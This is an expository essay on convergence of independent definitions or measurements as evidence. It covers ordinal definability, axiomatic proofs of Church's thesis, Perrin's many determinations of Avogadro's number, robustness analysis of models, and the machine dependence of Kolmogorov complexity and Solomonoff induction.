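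Gödel proposed taking all the ordinals as given. A set is ordinal definable if a formula of set theory picks it out with the help of some ordinals. Every ordinal then defines itself, so there is no least undefinable ordinal. Adding "ordinal definable" to the language yields no new ordinal definable sets, so the concept resists diagonalization in the same way he had admired in computability. He also considered his own constructible universe but rejected it because one can define sets of whole numbers that nobody can prove to be constructible.

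According to Kennedy, neither candidate here has all the virtues that computability combines. The constructible universe is conceptually clear and stable but too small. The collection of hereditarily ordinal definable sets (those that are ordinal definable, along with all their members, members of members and so on) is larger but less clear. Set theorists can also change which sentences are true in it by forcing, a technique for building new universes of sets.

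Many logics yield the constructible universe, but others yield its rival, the hereditarily ordinal definable sets. John Myhill and Dana Scott showed that the same construction gives these sets when it uses second-order logic, which can also quantify over all subsets of a domain. Third- and fourth-order logic give them too. Kennedy, Magidor and Väänänen found a further logic that gives neither, if there are sufficiently large infinite numbers. So there are at least two groups of equivalent definitions, and agreement within a group doesn't show which group is right. On Kennedy's account, Gödel wanted to make "comprehensibility by our mind" exact. Nobody has produced an analysis of that comparable to Turing's analysis of a clerk doing sums.

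### Axioms for computability

Gödel's 1934 suggestion, to find axioms for effective calculability and reason from them, eventually led to results. Gandy's came first, in 1980, though they were about machines. Unlike a clerk, who changes one symbol at a time, a machine can change any number of its parts at once. In the Game of Life, for example, all the cells of a grid update together, each turning on or off according to the state of its neighbours. Gandy laid down four principles for discrete, deterministic machines. The most important rules out instantaneous action at a distance, so that what happens to a part in one step depends only on its immediate surroundings. He proved that the successive states of any such machine form a computable sequence. He also showed that weakening the principles in almost any way admits devices that can calculate every function of whole numbers.

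Israel (2002), in *Reflections on Godel's and Gandy's Reflections on Turing's Thesis*, pairs Gandy with Gödel because both raised the possibility of procedures that don't reduce to Turing's basic steps. Gandy's parallel machines can make more than one change per step, but they still compute nothing that a Turing machine can't. Gödel's developing mind might compute something more, if it could carry out a procedure at all.

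Sieg returned to the human calculator and turned Turing's limits on what the calculator can do into axioms of boundedness and locality. He stated the axioms for any finite arrangement of symbols and proved that a Turing machine can simulate any system that satisfies them. This proof supplies the argument that Gandy had found missing from Turing's step from calculation on paper to calculation on a tape.

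Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A natural axiomatization of computability and proof of Church's Thesis*, started from algorithms of any kind, including ones that work directly on geometrical figures or abstract structures. Their first three postulates are roughly that an algorithm proceeds in discrete steps, that its states are mathematical structures whose particular representation doesn't matter, and that a fixed, finite set of expressions determines what it examines and changes in each step. These don't imply computability, because an algorithm might have a non-recursive function among its basic operations. A fourth postulate restricts the operations available at the start to elementary arithmetic. They derive Church's thesis from all four postulates, and they derive Turing's thesis by replacing arithmetic with basic operations on strings.

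One can object that such a proof still leaves an informal claim unproved. The theorem is that whatever satisfies the axioms is recursive. To reach the claim about effective calculability, we also need the premise that every effective procedure satisfies the axioms, which is as informal as the original thesis. Kennedy makes the general point in *Gödel’s Turing* that mathematics cannot prove the "fit" of an exact definition to an intuitive idea.

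The objection is right, but the new premise is easier to examine than the old one. The claim that every calculable function is recursive covers an enormous class of functions, and it's hard to know where to look for a mistake. Anybody can check from experience whether a person can take in only so many symbols at a glance, and a critic who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. However, the three axiom systems provide little independent confirmation of one another, because they all limit how much can affect a single step. If that idea were wrong, all three would fail.

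Saul Kripke argued for Turing's conclusion in 2013 without assuming a limit on perception. He treated a computation as a deduction from its instructions and assumed that first-order logic can express any such deduction, a premise known as Hilbert's thesis. Gödel's completeness theorem then guarantees a formal proof of each correct value, and a machine can search for it. Because Kripke's premise is so different from Turing's, the agreement between the two arguments is better evidence than another set of boundedness axioms would be.

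### Did Turing find the concept or make it?

The logician Wilfrid Hodges doubted that anyone could verify that Turing's definition matches a prior intuition, because work like Turing's can create intuitions. "As soon as we read it", he wrote, "we lose our previous innocence." A reader who finds the definition obviously right may only be reporting what Turing has taught them to mean by "mechanical". Gödel described the same experience but drew the opposite conclusion. He told the philosopher Hao Wang that logicians had not perceived the concept sharply before Turing "brought us to the right perspective", and that Turing's definition was correct and unique.

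The definition would strike a reader the same way in either case, so that reaction can't decide between them. What people thought beforehand is better evidence. Hilbert had asked for a mechanical method of deciding which formulas of logic are provable, and mathematicians understood the request. In 1934 Gödel had enough of a concept to find λ-definability unsatisfactory, though not enough to say what was wrong with it. Church proposed his thesis before he knew of Turing's work, so Turing can't have created Church's belief that this class of functions was the right one. The convergence of the 1930s therefore provides some evidence that the direct analysis can't provide by itself. It doesn't remove Hodges's doubt altogether, because although people before 1936 had firm views about particular methods they could carry out, very few had ever had to judge the limits of all possible methods.

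## Atoms and Avogadro's number: agreement as evidence in science

Gödel accepted the definitions of computability only after Turing had argued for one of them directly. Chen finds a similar history in physics, where Jean Perrin measured Avogadro's number in about thirteen ways, got roughly the same answer each time, and concluded that molecules exist. Leading scientists had rejected atoms into the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Perrin's experiments with removing any remaining scientific opposition, but philosophers disagree about whether scientists were convinced by the agreement among his results.

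Avogadro's number, N, is the number of molecules in a mole of a substance. A mole of oxygen gas weighs 32 grams, and a mole of helium weighs 4 grams. According to Scientific American, in 1865 the Austrian schoolteacher Josef Loschmidt made the first estimate of how many particles a gas contains. Nobody could see a molecule, so whatever method scientists used, they had to infer the number from something visible.

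### Perrin's measurements

In the method he trusted most, Perrin suspended tiny grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, in water and counted them under a microscope at different heights. The grains jitter constantly (this is Brownian motion), which keeps them from all settling at the bottom. Perrin reasoned that they should thin out with height as air does. At 0 °C, oxygen thins by half about every 5 kilometres. Suppose that grains at the same temperature thin by half every twentieth of a millimetre, a distance a hundred million times shorter. Each grain, allowing for buoyancy, then weighs a hundred million times as much as an oxygen molecule. Once we know the weight of a grain we know the weight of a molecule, and dividing 32 grams by that gives N. In general, if n′ and n are the concentrations of grains at two levels a height h apart,

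ln(n′/n) = N · mg(1 − d/D)h / RT,

where m and D are the mass and density of a grain, d is the density of the water, g is the acceleration due to gravity, T is the temperature and R is the gas constant.

Another method counts the helium atoms that radium produces. Perrin (1916), in *Atoms*, reports that a gram of radium emits 34 billion alpha particles a second, each of which becomes a helium atom. That makes about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ atoms a year, with a measured volume of 39 cubic millimetres. A mole of helium fills 22.4 litres, so it must contain about 62 × 10²² atoms.

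Since 2019 the international system of units has defined N as exactly 6.02214076 × 10²³. Here are eight of Perrin's thirteen values beside it.

| Phenomenon | N, in units of 10²² | Difference from today's 60.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 | +3% |
| Height distribution of grains | 68.3 | +13% |
| Rotation of grains | 65 | +8% |
| Milkiness of a fluid near its critical point | 75 | +25% |
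| Blue of the sky | 60 (Perrin added a question mark) | 0% |
| Spectrum of a glowing cavity | 64 | +6% |
| Helium from radioactive decay | 64 | +6% |
| Rate at which radium disappears | 71 | +18% |

Perrin wrote that the agreement gave the existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty". Coko notes in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* that Perrin thought his height experiment could have given any result from zero to infinity. Compared with that, a range from 60 to 75 seems narrow.

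The same figures are much worse evidence for the value of N. Eleven of the thirteen are too high. Their average is about 66, and if we treat them as independent measurements, today's value lies more than four standard errors below it. Independent errors would rarely be so consistently in one direction, so some of the methods probably shared a source of error. For example, Perrin used the same count of alpha particles in his calculations from the helium that radium produces, the radium that disappears and the energy it radiates. If that count were a tenth too high, all three results would be a tenth too high.

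Other results were more plausibly independent. By the end of 1908, Perrin's height experiments had given 70.5, Max Planck had obtained 61 and Hendrik Lorentz 77 from the theory of radiation, and Ernest Rutherford's work on radioactivity had given values between 62 and 77. Perrin considered himself lucky that most of these researchers had worked at the same time as he did, without knowing one another's results. Later figures did not have this advantage. Einstein recalculated his own and obtained 65.6, which the Einstein Papers' *Dissertation on Molecular Dimensions* describes as close to the values from gases and radiation. If scientists mostly recheck results that stand out, the revised results can agree more closely than the original measurements did.

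### From consilience to robustness

In 1840, William Whewell used the term "consilience of inductions" for cases where a hypothesis formed to explain one class of facts also explains a different class. His favourite example was Newton's theory of gravity, which explained both the planets' orbits and the slow wobble of the Earth's axis. Whewell knew of no case in which consilience had supported a hypothesis that later turned out to be false. Newton's theory has since been shown to be strictly false, although it is still an excellent approximation.

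Biologists took up the question while using models they knew to be false. In 1966 Richard Levins, who studied animal populations, recommended analyzing one problem with several models that simplify it differently but share a central biological assumption. If the models all give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on the simplifications. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, quotes Levins's slogan, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers call a result robust when several such models all give it.

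A standard example concerns predators and prey. If there are V prey and P predators, the simplest model is

dV/dt = rV − aVP
dP/dt = baVP − mP,

where r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate of capture and b the number of new predators per capture. The populations balance when V = m/(ab) and P = r/a. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so it leaves more prey and fewer predators. If we add a limit on how many prey the land can feed, the equations change but the pesticide still has the same effect.

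In 1981 William Wimsatt explained why such agreement should count as evidence. If each of n methods has probability p of misleading us, and they fail independently, the probability that all of them mislead us is pⁿ. For three methods with p = 0.2, that is 0.8 per cent. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that models built by Levins's recipe cannot be independent, because the recipe requires them to share an assumption. If that assumption is false, the models can all agree on something false.

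The pesticide example shows how this could happen. Both versions of the model assume that predators never interfere with one another. To drop that assumption from the simple model, we can subtract cP² from the second equation, where c measures the strength of interference. Suppose the pesticide adds the same amount to both death rates. If c is greater than a, the pesticide now leaves fewer prey, because the drop in predator numbers reduces their losses from interference by more than the poison raises their death rate. Models without interference would all have agreed that the pesticide leaves more prey, however many of them we compared.

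Michael Weisberg replied to Orzack and Sober in *Robustness Analysis* (2006). He argued that comparing models helps us find the common structure that produces their shared result. We then learn that if a real population has this structure, the result will follow, other things being equal. We need observation to tell whether the population has the structure. This is a good defence of the practice, but it requires conceding that agreement among models alone can't show that their common assumption is true.

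Schupbach defends robustness without requiring independence. According to Schupbach, a new method is worth adding if it can rule out a rival explanation of the agreement so far. For example, when Robert Brown first saw pollen grains moving in water in 1827, he thought the movement might be peculiar to that species. Other kinds of pollen moved too, which ruled out that explanation but not a vital force in living matter. Brown then tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they also moved. These experiments were alike in most respects, so an error in one would often have meant an error in the next. Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that Schupbach's account has limits when the methods are models.

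By the same test, Péter's extra schemes of recursion added little, because none of them could have shown the limits of primitive recursion, as Ackermann's function did.

Jacob Stegenga and Tarun Menon (2017) warn that two methods can use different materials or theories without being independent. The support their results give a hypothesis together depends on how probable it is that both occur if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Suppose each of two results has probability 0.6 if the hypothesis is true and 0.4 if it is false. Suppose also that the probability of both occurring is 0.2 if the hypothesis is true but 0.4 if it is false, because a single fault would produce both. Then either result alone favours the hypothesis by three to two, but the two together count against it by two to one.

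### Was it the agreement that convinced people?

Chen cites two philosophers who doubt that the number of methods settled the matter. Maddy notes that different ways of computing atomic weights had already converged by 1860. She thinks Perrin supplied a new type of evidence when he traced the irregular paths of single grains and confirmed Einstein's predictions about them. Robert Hudson doubts that thirteen methods could settle the matter if ten could not. He credits the height experiment, in which visible grains behave as a small-scale model of an atmosphere. On his reading, as Ruey-Lin Chen and Jonathon Hricko explain it, Perrin then used the value from that experiment to check the other methods, as one calibrates an instrument against a standard.

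Coko's history makes it hard to separate the height experiment from the agreement. In his first paper on it, from 1908, Perrin compared the pressure exerted by his grains with the pressure the theory of gases gave for the same number of molecules, and found them almost equal. His result depended on several doubtful assumptions, such as that the ordinary law for the drag on a ball moving through liquid holds for microscopic grains. The match with the theory of gases, which did not rely on the same assumptions, supported both the result and the method. So Hudson's standard already got its authority from an agreement, though between two methods rather than thirteen. That agreement could also have failed, since the first attempts to test Einstein's theory of Brownian motion gave results that conflicted with Perrin's, and he had to do more experiments.

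In *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, van Fraassen (2008) argues that the debate starts from a mistaken idea of what Perrin achieved. Every calculation of N takes the molecular theory for granted, just as measuring mass with weights and a pulley takes Newton's laws for granted. On this view, Perrin showed that the theory's central quantity can be measured and that different measurements agree. A good theory has to meet that requirement, but meeting it doesn't prove the theory true. Chen and Hricko agree that the measurements can't confirm the theories used to make them, but they think a constant number of particles per mole justifies believing in separate particles of some kind.

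Perrin saw that one could state the agreement without mentioning molecules. If we eliminate Avogadro's number, N, from his thirteen equations, we get twelve that connect only observable quantities. For example, someone who measured the yellow light from a furnace of molten iron could predict how fast tiny spheres would spread through water. Perrin advised against stopping at these equations, because nobody would have found the connections without the idea of molecules.

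Chen suggests, as "a leap of faith", that Perrin's detection of atoms played the same role as Turing's analysis, since each exposed what the earlier results had been converging on. He doesn't claim that physics and conceptual analysis are held to the same standards. The order of events does match, but if Coko is right, the comparison overstates the strength of Perrin's experiment, because nobody could trust it until it agreed with another method. Turing's argument about the clerk would be just as persuasive if nobody had ever proved an equivalence.

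### How a shared error limits the evidence

An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference a shared error can make. Suppose we start with a probability of 0.5 that a set of definitions has captured a concept. If it has, the definitions all agree. If it hasn't, there is a probability s that a shared error makes them all agree anyway. Failing that, each definition after the first agrees with it by chance with probability q. The probability that k definitions agree without capturing the concept is therefore

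s + (1 − s)qᵏ⁻¹,

and once we learn that they do agree, the probability of capture becomes

1 / (1 + s + (1 − s)qᵏ⁻¹).

With s = 0.2, q = 0.1 and two definitions, this is 1/1.28, or about 0.78. The table keeps q at 0.1 and varies s and the number of definitions.

| Agreeing definitions | s = 0 | s = 0.02 | s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 5 | over 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
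| Upper limit | 1 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

If there is no shared error, as in Wimsatt's argument, enough agreeing definitions can make us as certain as we like. With s = 0.2, the probability can't exceed 1/1.2, or about 0.83, and three definitions almost reach that limit. Cutting s to 0.02 raises the limit to about 0.98. Agreement can multiply the odds that the concept has been captured by at most 1/s, which is 5 when s = 0.2 and 50 when s = 0.02.

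Kreisel's worry about systematic error concerns s. Someone who has three agreeing definitions and shares that worry should look for a definition that avoids the suspected assumption, or for a direct analysis such as Turing's. A fourth definition built on the same assumption would add almost no evidence.

### Why the calculation fits mathematics badly

Perrin could prepare new grains and count again, and each count might have come out differently. Whether two definitions are equivalent, however, is fixed once they are written down, and a proof settles it for every case. A perfect reasoner would already know the answer and learn nothing from the proof, which philosophers call the problem of logical omniscience. The problem also arises for results that scientists derive from models. Lehtinen argues that agreement there confirms a result by strengthening its indirect links to evidence, without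 making it highly probable in itself. In the calculation, q can only describe a person's uncertainty about which definitions people will write down and whether those definitions will turn out to be equivalent.

The value of q also varies from one definition to the next. A new definition that meets the conditions of Kleene's equivalence proof is certain to agree with the earlier ones, so its q is 1. If the first two definitions gave a probability of 0.78, ten more of this kind would not change it.

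Finding a realistic value for s is harder still. Physicists can check how far past measurements of a constant were from the value accepted later. Nobody has a comparable record of informal concepts whose true extension eventually became known, so we can't count how often agreeing definitions missed it. The variants of primitive recursion are one clear miss, but one case isn't enough to estimate a rate.

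The calculation also counts the definitions as a success only if all of them capture the concept. Two definitions that disagree can't both capture it, but one of them may still be exactly right.

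## Algorithmic complexity and its dependence on the chosen machine

The definitions of computable function agree exactly, but measures of algorithmic complexity agree only up to a constant, whose size depends on the machines we compare. The informal idea is that some strings of symbols are easier to describe than others. Three words describe a million zeros, but a million coin tosses usually have no description much shorter than the full list of results. To make this exact, we fix a machine U that reads a program written in 0s and 1s and prints a string. The complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print it:

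Cᵤ(x) = the least |p| such that U(p) = x,

where |p| is the number of bits in p. Most people call this Kolmogorov complexity, though three people arrived at it in the 1960s while working on different problems.

### Three discoveries

Ray Solomonoff, who had attended Carnap's courses as a student in Chicago, wanted to make predictions and hoped to improve on Carnap's theory of inductive reasoning. We can use Bayes's rule to revise probabilities when evidence comes in, but we need some probabilities to start from. Solomonoff looked for a single starting assignment that would work for every problem. In a report of November 1960, he proposed giving a sequence the probability 2⁻ⁿ if the shortest program that produces it on a general-purpose computer has n binary digits. Complexity was only "a side product" of this, according to Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*. Solomonoff (1964),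 in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, set out four versions of the idea and thought it likely but not certain that the first was equivalent to the other three.

Andrei Kolmogorov, who had given probability theory its standard axioms, came to complexity from information theory and the problem of randomness. He began lecturing on it in Moscow around 1961 and published his definition in 1965. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) quotes his statement that he reached similar conclusions "before becoming aware of Solomonoff's work, in 1963–1964".

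Gregory Chaitin studied how long a program has to be to compute a finite sequence. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, report that his first paper, from 1966, doesn't define the modern notion, although histories often date his discovery to it. In that paper he studied quantities specific to Turing machines and didn't ask whether another kind of machine would do better. He addressed that question in his second paper, from 1969, where he constructed a machine M* and noted that for any other machine M there is a constant c such that no sequence needs a program more than c bits longer on M* than on M. Gács and Vitányi call Chaitin the third inventor and credit him with a proper definition at the end of one of his papers. If Bauwens and colleagues are right about the first paper, he published the modern notion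 four years after Kolmogorov.

Solomonoff and Kolmogorov are a good example of independence, since they worked apart and on different problems. They wrote down practically the same formula, whereas it took a theorem to show that λ-formulas and Turing machines define the same functions. Their agreement suggests that the idea is a natural one, but it doesn't test their shared assumption that a description is a program, however long the program takes to run.

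Solomonoff and Kolmogorov differed slightly over which machines to allow. Solomonoff required U to be universal in the strong sense that for every machine V there is a fixed string v such that U, given v followed by any program p, does what V does with p. Kolmogorov required only that U be optimal, meaning that it never needs more than a constant number of extra bits compared with any other machine. Solomonoff's condition implies Kolmogorov's, but the converse fails. A machine that accepts only programs of even length can be optimal, because we can pad odd-length programs with one extra bit, but no fixed string put in front of the programs lets it imitate a machine that accepts programs of every length.

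Bauwens and colleagues prove that for every optimal machine, some universal machine gives every string exactly the same complexity. A program that begins with a long enough run of zeros is never the shortest program for any string, because one could describe the run more briefly. They therefore reassign all programs that begin with this run to a universal machine, without changing any string's complexity.

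### The invariance theorem

Suppose U and V are both universal in Solomonoff's sense. Let t be a shortest string that makes U imitate V, so that U(tp) = V(p) for every program p. If p is a shortest program for x on V, then tp is a program for x on U, though perhaps not the shortest. Therefore

Cᵤ(x) ≤ |t| + Cᵥ(x).

By the same argument, Cᵥ(x) ≤ |s| + Cᵤ(x), where s is a shortest string that makes V imitate U. If c is the larger of |t| and |s|, the two complexities differ by at most c for every string x, which is the invariance theorem. The constant c is the length of a translating program, and the same program works for every string. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the programming languages LISP and Python as an example.

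This theorem requires more than universality in the ordinary sense. The same notes describe a machine W that accepts only inputs made of i ones, a zero and q further ones, then runs the ith Turing machine on the number q. W can compute anything a Turing machine can. But where another machine reads a program as a 20-digit binary number, W may need about a million ones. This extra length has no upper limit, so no constant bounds the difference between the complexities given by W and those given by an optimal machine. We have good reason to exclude W, because a measure of the shortest description should not use a wasteful notation. Still, the theorem covers only machines with a sufficiently economical notation, and the Church–Turing thesis doesn't supply that condition.

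Many results don't depend on the machine. For example, no program can compute the complexity of every string, even to within a constant. The definition of random infinite sequences in *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) only requires some constant to exist, so it picks out the same sequences on every universal machine. Other statements do depend on the machine, such as whether a string's complexity is even or odd, because some universal machines give every string an even complexity and others give every string an odd one.

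### How much a constant can change

Suppose the constant for U and V is 100 bits. The theorem then allows these values for two strings.

| String | Complexity on U | Complexity on V |
|---|---|---|
| x | 40 | 120 |
| y | 90 | 60 |

Neither value changes by more than 100 bits, but x is simpler than y on U and more complex on V. The theorem guarantees that two strings keep their order only if their complexities differ by more than 200 bits, since one may rise by 100 while the other falls by 100. If one string has a complexity of a million bits and another of two million, the choice between U and V can't change which is simpler.

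However, no single constant covers all pairs of machines. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a string s of a million random bits and an ordinary universal machine, on which s almost certainly has no short program. He then defines a second machine that prints s when given the program 0, and when given a 1 followed by anything else, does what the ordinary machine does with the rest. The second machine is universal and makes every other string at most one bit more complex, but s now has a one-bit program. The same construction works for any string. The theorem still holds, because a program that makes the ordinary machine imitate the second one has to contain s, so the constant for this pair is about a million bits.

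Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a machine without some arbitrariness, but he expected the complexities on reasonable machines to differ by "hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands". That would make the complexity of *War and Peace* well defined for practical purposes. Levin wanted a difference of only tens of bits, because complexity often appears in an exponent. Bauwens and colleagues suggest 10,000 to 100,000 bits, by rough analogy with interpreters. An interpreter for one language written in another is a translating program, and a compact one took several kilobytes on 8-bit computers.

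Levin's concern about exponents applies when we try to show that somebody faked a series of coin tosses. Every record of 1,000 tosses has the same probability, 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so improbability alone can't single out a suspicious one. We can instead multiply the probability by 2 to the power of the record's complexity, to allow for all the equally simple patterns that would also have looked suspicious. If the record has complexity 950, the result is 2⁻⁵⁰, or less than one in a quadrillion, which is overwhelming evidence of fraud. But the same record could have complexity 1,000 on another machine, which would make the result 1 and leave no evidence of fraud. Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope of using a specific complexity function as a standard of proof in court. They suggest that the probabilities a large language model assigns might serve instead, but people would have to agree on a model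 and its training data.

### Plain, prefix and monotone complexity

The definition so far allows any string of bits to be a program, which gives plain complexity, C. The machine also needs the location of the program's end, but C does not count this information in the program's length. Prefix complexity, K, removes this uncounted information by allowing only machines on which no valid program is the beginning of another, so the bits alone determine where the program ends.

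Prefix complexity K and plain complexity C differ by more than a constant. If we choose a program's bits by tossing a coin, we get a particular program of length n with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For K, no valid program begins another, so these probabilities can't overlap and add up to at most 1. The sum of 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾ over all strings x is therefore at most 1. Suppose K(x) never exceeded C(x) by more than c bits. Any string of length n has plain complexity at most n plus some constant b, because a program can quote it. The 2ⁿ strings of length n would then contribute at least 2ⁿ · 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᵇ⁺ᶜ⁾ = 2⁻⁽ᵇ⁺ᶜ⁾ to the sum. That amount is the same for every n, so the sum would be infinite, contradicting the bound of 1.

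The gap is never large, though. We can make a plain program self-delimiting by stating its length first, in a code that marks its own end. This adds about 2 log₂ n + 2 bits to a program of n bits, or about 42 bits to a million-bit program.

Monotone complexity, Km, suits prediction, where sequences keep growing. A monotone machine prints its output bit by bit and can't erase any of it, and Km(x) is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. The output of a program that prints zeros forever begins with every string of zeros, so Km of such a string never exceeds that program's length. C and K have no upper limit on these strings, because each n needs a different program to print exactly n zeros and stop, and only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length.

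Levin's *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* explains why such small gaps mattered. The information shared by two strings x and y is K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y), where K(x, y) is the complexity of the pair. This can be small even when the complexities are large, so a logarithmic error can be larger than the quantity being measured. Kolmogorov's original definition of shared information gave different values depending on which string came first, and these agreed only to within such an error.

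Within each kind of complexity the agreement can be much closer. Chaitin defined prefix complexity using machines on which no program is the beginning of another. Levin allowed one program to be the beginning of another if both print the same string. A third definition, which doesn't use machines, considers all functions K with whole-number values that a program can approximate from above and for which the sum of 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾ is at most 1, and takes one that is smallest up to a constant. Bauwens and colleagues prove that the three approaches give exactly the same set of functions. When the program also receives a second string, they know only that the complexities agree up to a constant.

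Even so, the choice of machine can affect properties that logicians care about. Andrei Muchnik and Semyon Positselsky considered the set of pairs (x, n) in which n is greater than the prefix complexity of x. For some machines but not others, we could determine whether any given program halts by asking a list of questions about this set, all drawn up in advance.

### Levin's coding theorem

The invariance theorem compares one definition with itself on different machines. Levin's coding theorem compares different ideas. The first is K(x), the length of the shortest program for x. The second is Pᵤ(x), the probability that a prefix machine U prints x when coin tosses supply its program. Every program for x contributes to this probability, including the long ones. The third idea starts with all the ways of assigning probabilities to strings, with a total of at most 1, that a program can approximate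 from below. Levin showed that one of them, m, is largest up to a constant factor: for any other assignment q, there is a constant k such that q(x) ≤ k · m(x) for every x. As Vitányi (2012), in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability*, states the theorem,

−log₂ m(x) = −log₂ Pᵤ(x) = K(x),

with each equality holding up to a constant.

Half of the proof is easy. The shortest program for x contributes 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾ to Pᵤ(x), so Pᵤ(x) is at least 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾. A program can approximate Pᵤ from below by running U on more and more inputs, so Pᵤ is at most a constant times m.

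For the other half, we show that a string with a high value of m has a short program. We approximate m from below, and whenever the approximation to m(x) passes a new power of a half, 2⁻ᵏ, we reserve a program of length k + 1 for x. Suppose m(x) is 0.05. The approximation eventually passes 1/32 but never reaches 1/16, so we reserve programs of lengths 6, 7, 8 and so on. Their probabilities are 1/64, 1/128, 1/256 and so on, which add up to 1/32, less than m(x). In the same way, the total for every string is at most its value of m. The values of m add up to at most 1, so the probabilities of all the reserved programs do too, and we can therefore choose the programs so that none begins another. The shortest program reserved for x is at most two bits longer than −log₂ m(x), and translating it for U adds a constant.

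This is a better example of convergence than the agreement between Solomonoff's and Kolmogorov's formulas, because the idea of a shortest program gives no reason to expect that the many longer ones can be ignored. It also applies to prediction, where Gács and Vitányi conclude that relying on the shortest explanation of the data gives much the same result as counting all the explanations.

The theorem has limits. For monotone machines, Gács and Vitányi give only a bound of 2 log₂ Km(x) on the gap between program length and probability. Vitányi shows that a version for conditional probabilities fails if we define them in the usual way, as the joint probability of x and y divided by the probability of y. It holds if we define a largest assignment separately for conditional probabilities. The theorem also doesn't determine which machine to use. On Müller's rigged machine, s has a one-bit program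 and a probability above one half, so a string of a million random bits counts as extremely simple by both measures.

### The search for a privileged machine

Müller noticed that his rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, whereas the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. Perhaps natural machines are the ones that other machines can imitate after reading only a few bits. To make this exact, he used the fact that a universal machine, once it has read a bit, behaves like a possibly different machine from then on. If we keep supplying random bits and avoid those that lead to machines that are not universal, we get a random walk among the universal machines. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, we could use them to weight the machines and average out their differences.

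A random walk from one universal machine to another doesn't settle. Müller constructed a series of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃, … in which Mᵢ turns into Mᵢ₊₁ with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ. A walk that starts at M₁ moves along the series forever with probability ½ · ¾ · ⅞ · …, or about 0.289. It therefore has at least that chance of never returning to M₁, which rules out stable frequencies.

Some restricted sets of machines do have stable frequencies, but none of them is uniquely natural. Relabeling the outputs of all the machines in such a set by some computable rule gives another set that works equally well. Müller argues from this that every attempt to remove the constants must fail. To measure the complexity of the state of a gas, for example, we have to write the state as a string, and we might list the molecules' positions before their velocities or the other way round. Changing the format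 relabels the strings and can change their complexities.

This last claim is an argument, not a theorem. It seems right about any criterion that treats all computable labels alike, but a physicist may have good reasons to prefer one format, though they would come from physics rather than the theory of computation. Codings caused less trouble for computability because machines could translate between all the acceptable notations. Machines can translate here too, but the translating program's own length matters, because complexity is measured by program length.

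Others have simply proposed a machine. Levin described one in 1977, and Chaitin built one around a version of LISP. Bauwens and colleagues think nobody else has made essential use of either. John Tromp used combinatory logic, in which a universal program takes only 425 bits. With such a small language, he could calculate constants that other theorems leave unspecified. For example, the complexity of a pair of strings is at most the complexity of the first, plus the complexity of the second given a shortest program for the first, plus 1,876 bits. A small language is convenient, but we can't conclude from its size that it is the right one, because we have to measure that size in some language.

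Bauwens and colleagues propose designing the machine to suit the work. Suppose a proof requires the complexity of A(x) to stay close to that of x, for some computable operation A. We can build a new machine from U that reads the first digit of a program and runs the rest on U. If the first digit is 1, it outputs the result unchanged, and if it is 0, it applies A to the result first. Complexities rise by at most one bit, and A(x) is never more than one bit more complex than x. They extend this method to get a machine that satisfies about a hundred such requirements, with constants of about 10 bits. Carnap would have recognized the approach, since it judges a machine by how well it serves a purpose. It does not help someone who wants the true complexity of a particular string.

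### Prediction and the choice of language

Solomonoff wanted a starting point for reasoning that didn't depend on anyone's purposes. In its now-standard form, his method feeds random bits to a universal monotone machine and defines M(x) as the probability that the output begins with x. Given x, it assigns probability M(xb)/M(x) to b being the next symbol. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) defends the method as a formal account of inductive reasoning.

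Solomonoff proved that if a sequence comes from any computable probability distribution P, the expected squared differences between his method's predictions and the true probabilities have a finite sum over the whole infinite sequence. Gács and Vitányi illustrate this with a sequence that alternates the binary digits of π with random bits. The method's predictions approach certainty on the digits of π and one half on the random bits. The bound on the total error is essentially the complexity of P, so the method may make more bad predictions at first if the chosen machine makes P more complex.

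Suppose we have seen ten zeros and want the method to predict another. On an ordinary machine it probably will. But another machine could print ten zeros and then ones forever if its first input bit is 0, and behave like the ordinary machine on the remaining bits if the first is 1. If the ordinary machine gives ten zeros a probability of 0.1, the new one gives them 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. It gives ten zeros followed by a one a probability of at least 0.5, so after ten zeros it predicts a one with probability at least 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty with the word "grue", which applies to green things that we have already observed and to blue things that we have not. All the emeralds seen so far are both green and grue, and in a language with "grue" as a basic word, the prediction that the next emerald will be grue, and therefore blue, looks simple.

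Defenders reply that the choice of machine matters less as evidence comes in. An eleventh zero would refute the built-in rule, and from then on the two machines would make the same predictions. The general argument uses the fact that each machine's probabilities are at least a constant fraction of the other's. *Law without law* (2017) takes this fact as a reason to choose any universal machine and keep to it. Once we adjust the probabilities to add up to 1, both machines assign probability zero to the same events. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that such probabilities almost surely come to agree as the evidence grows.

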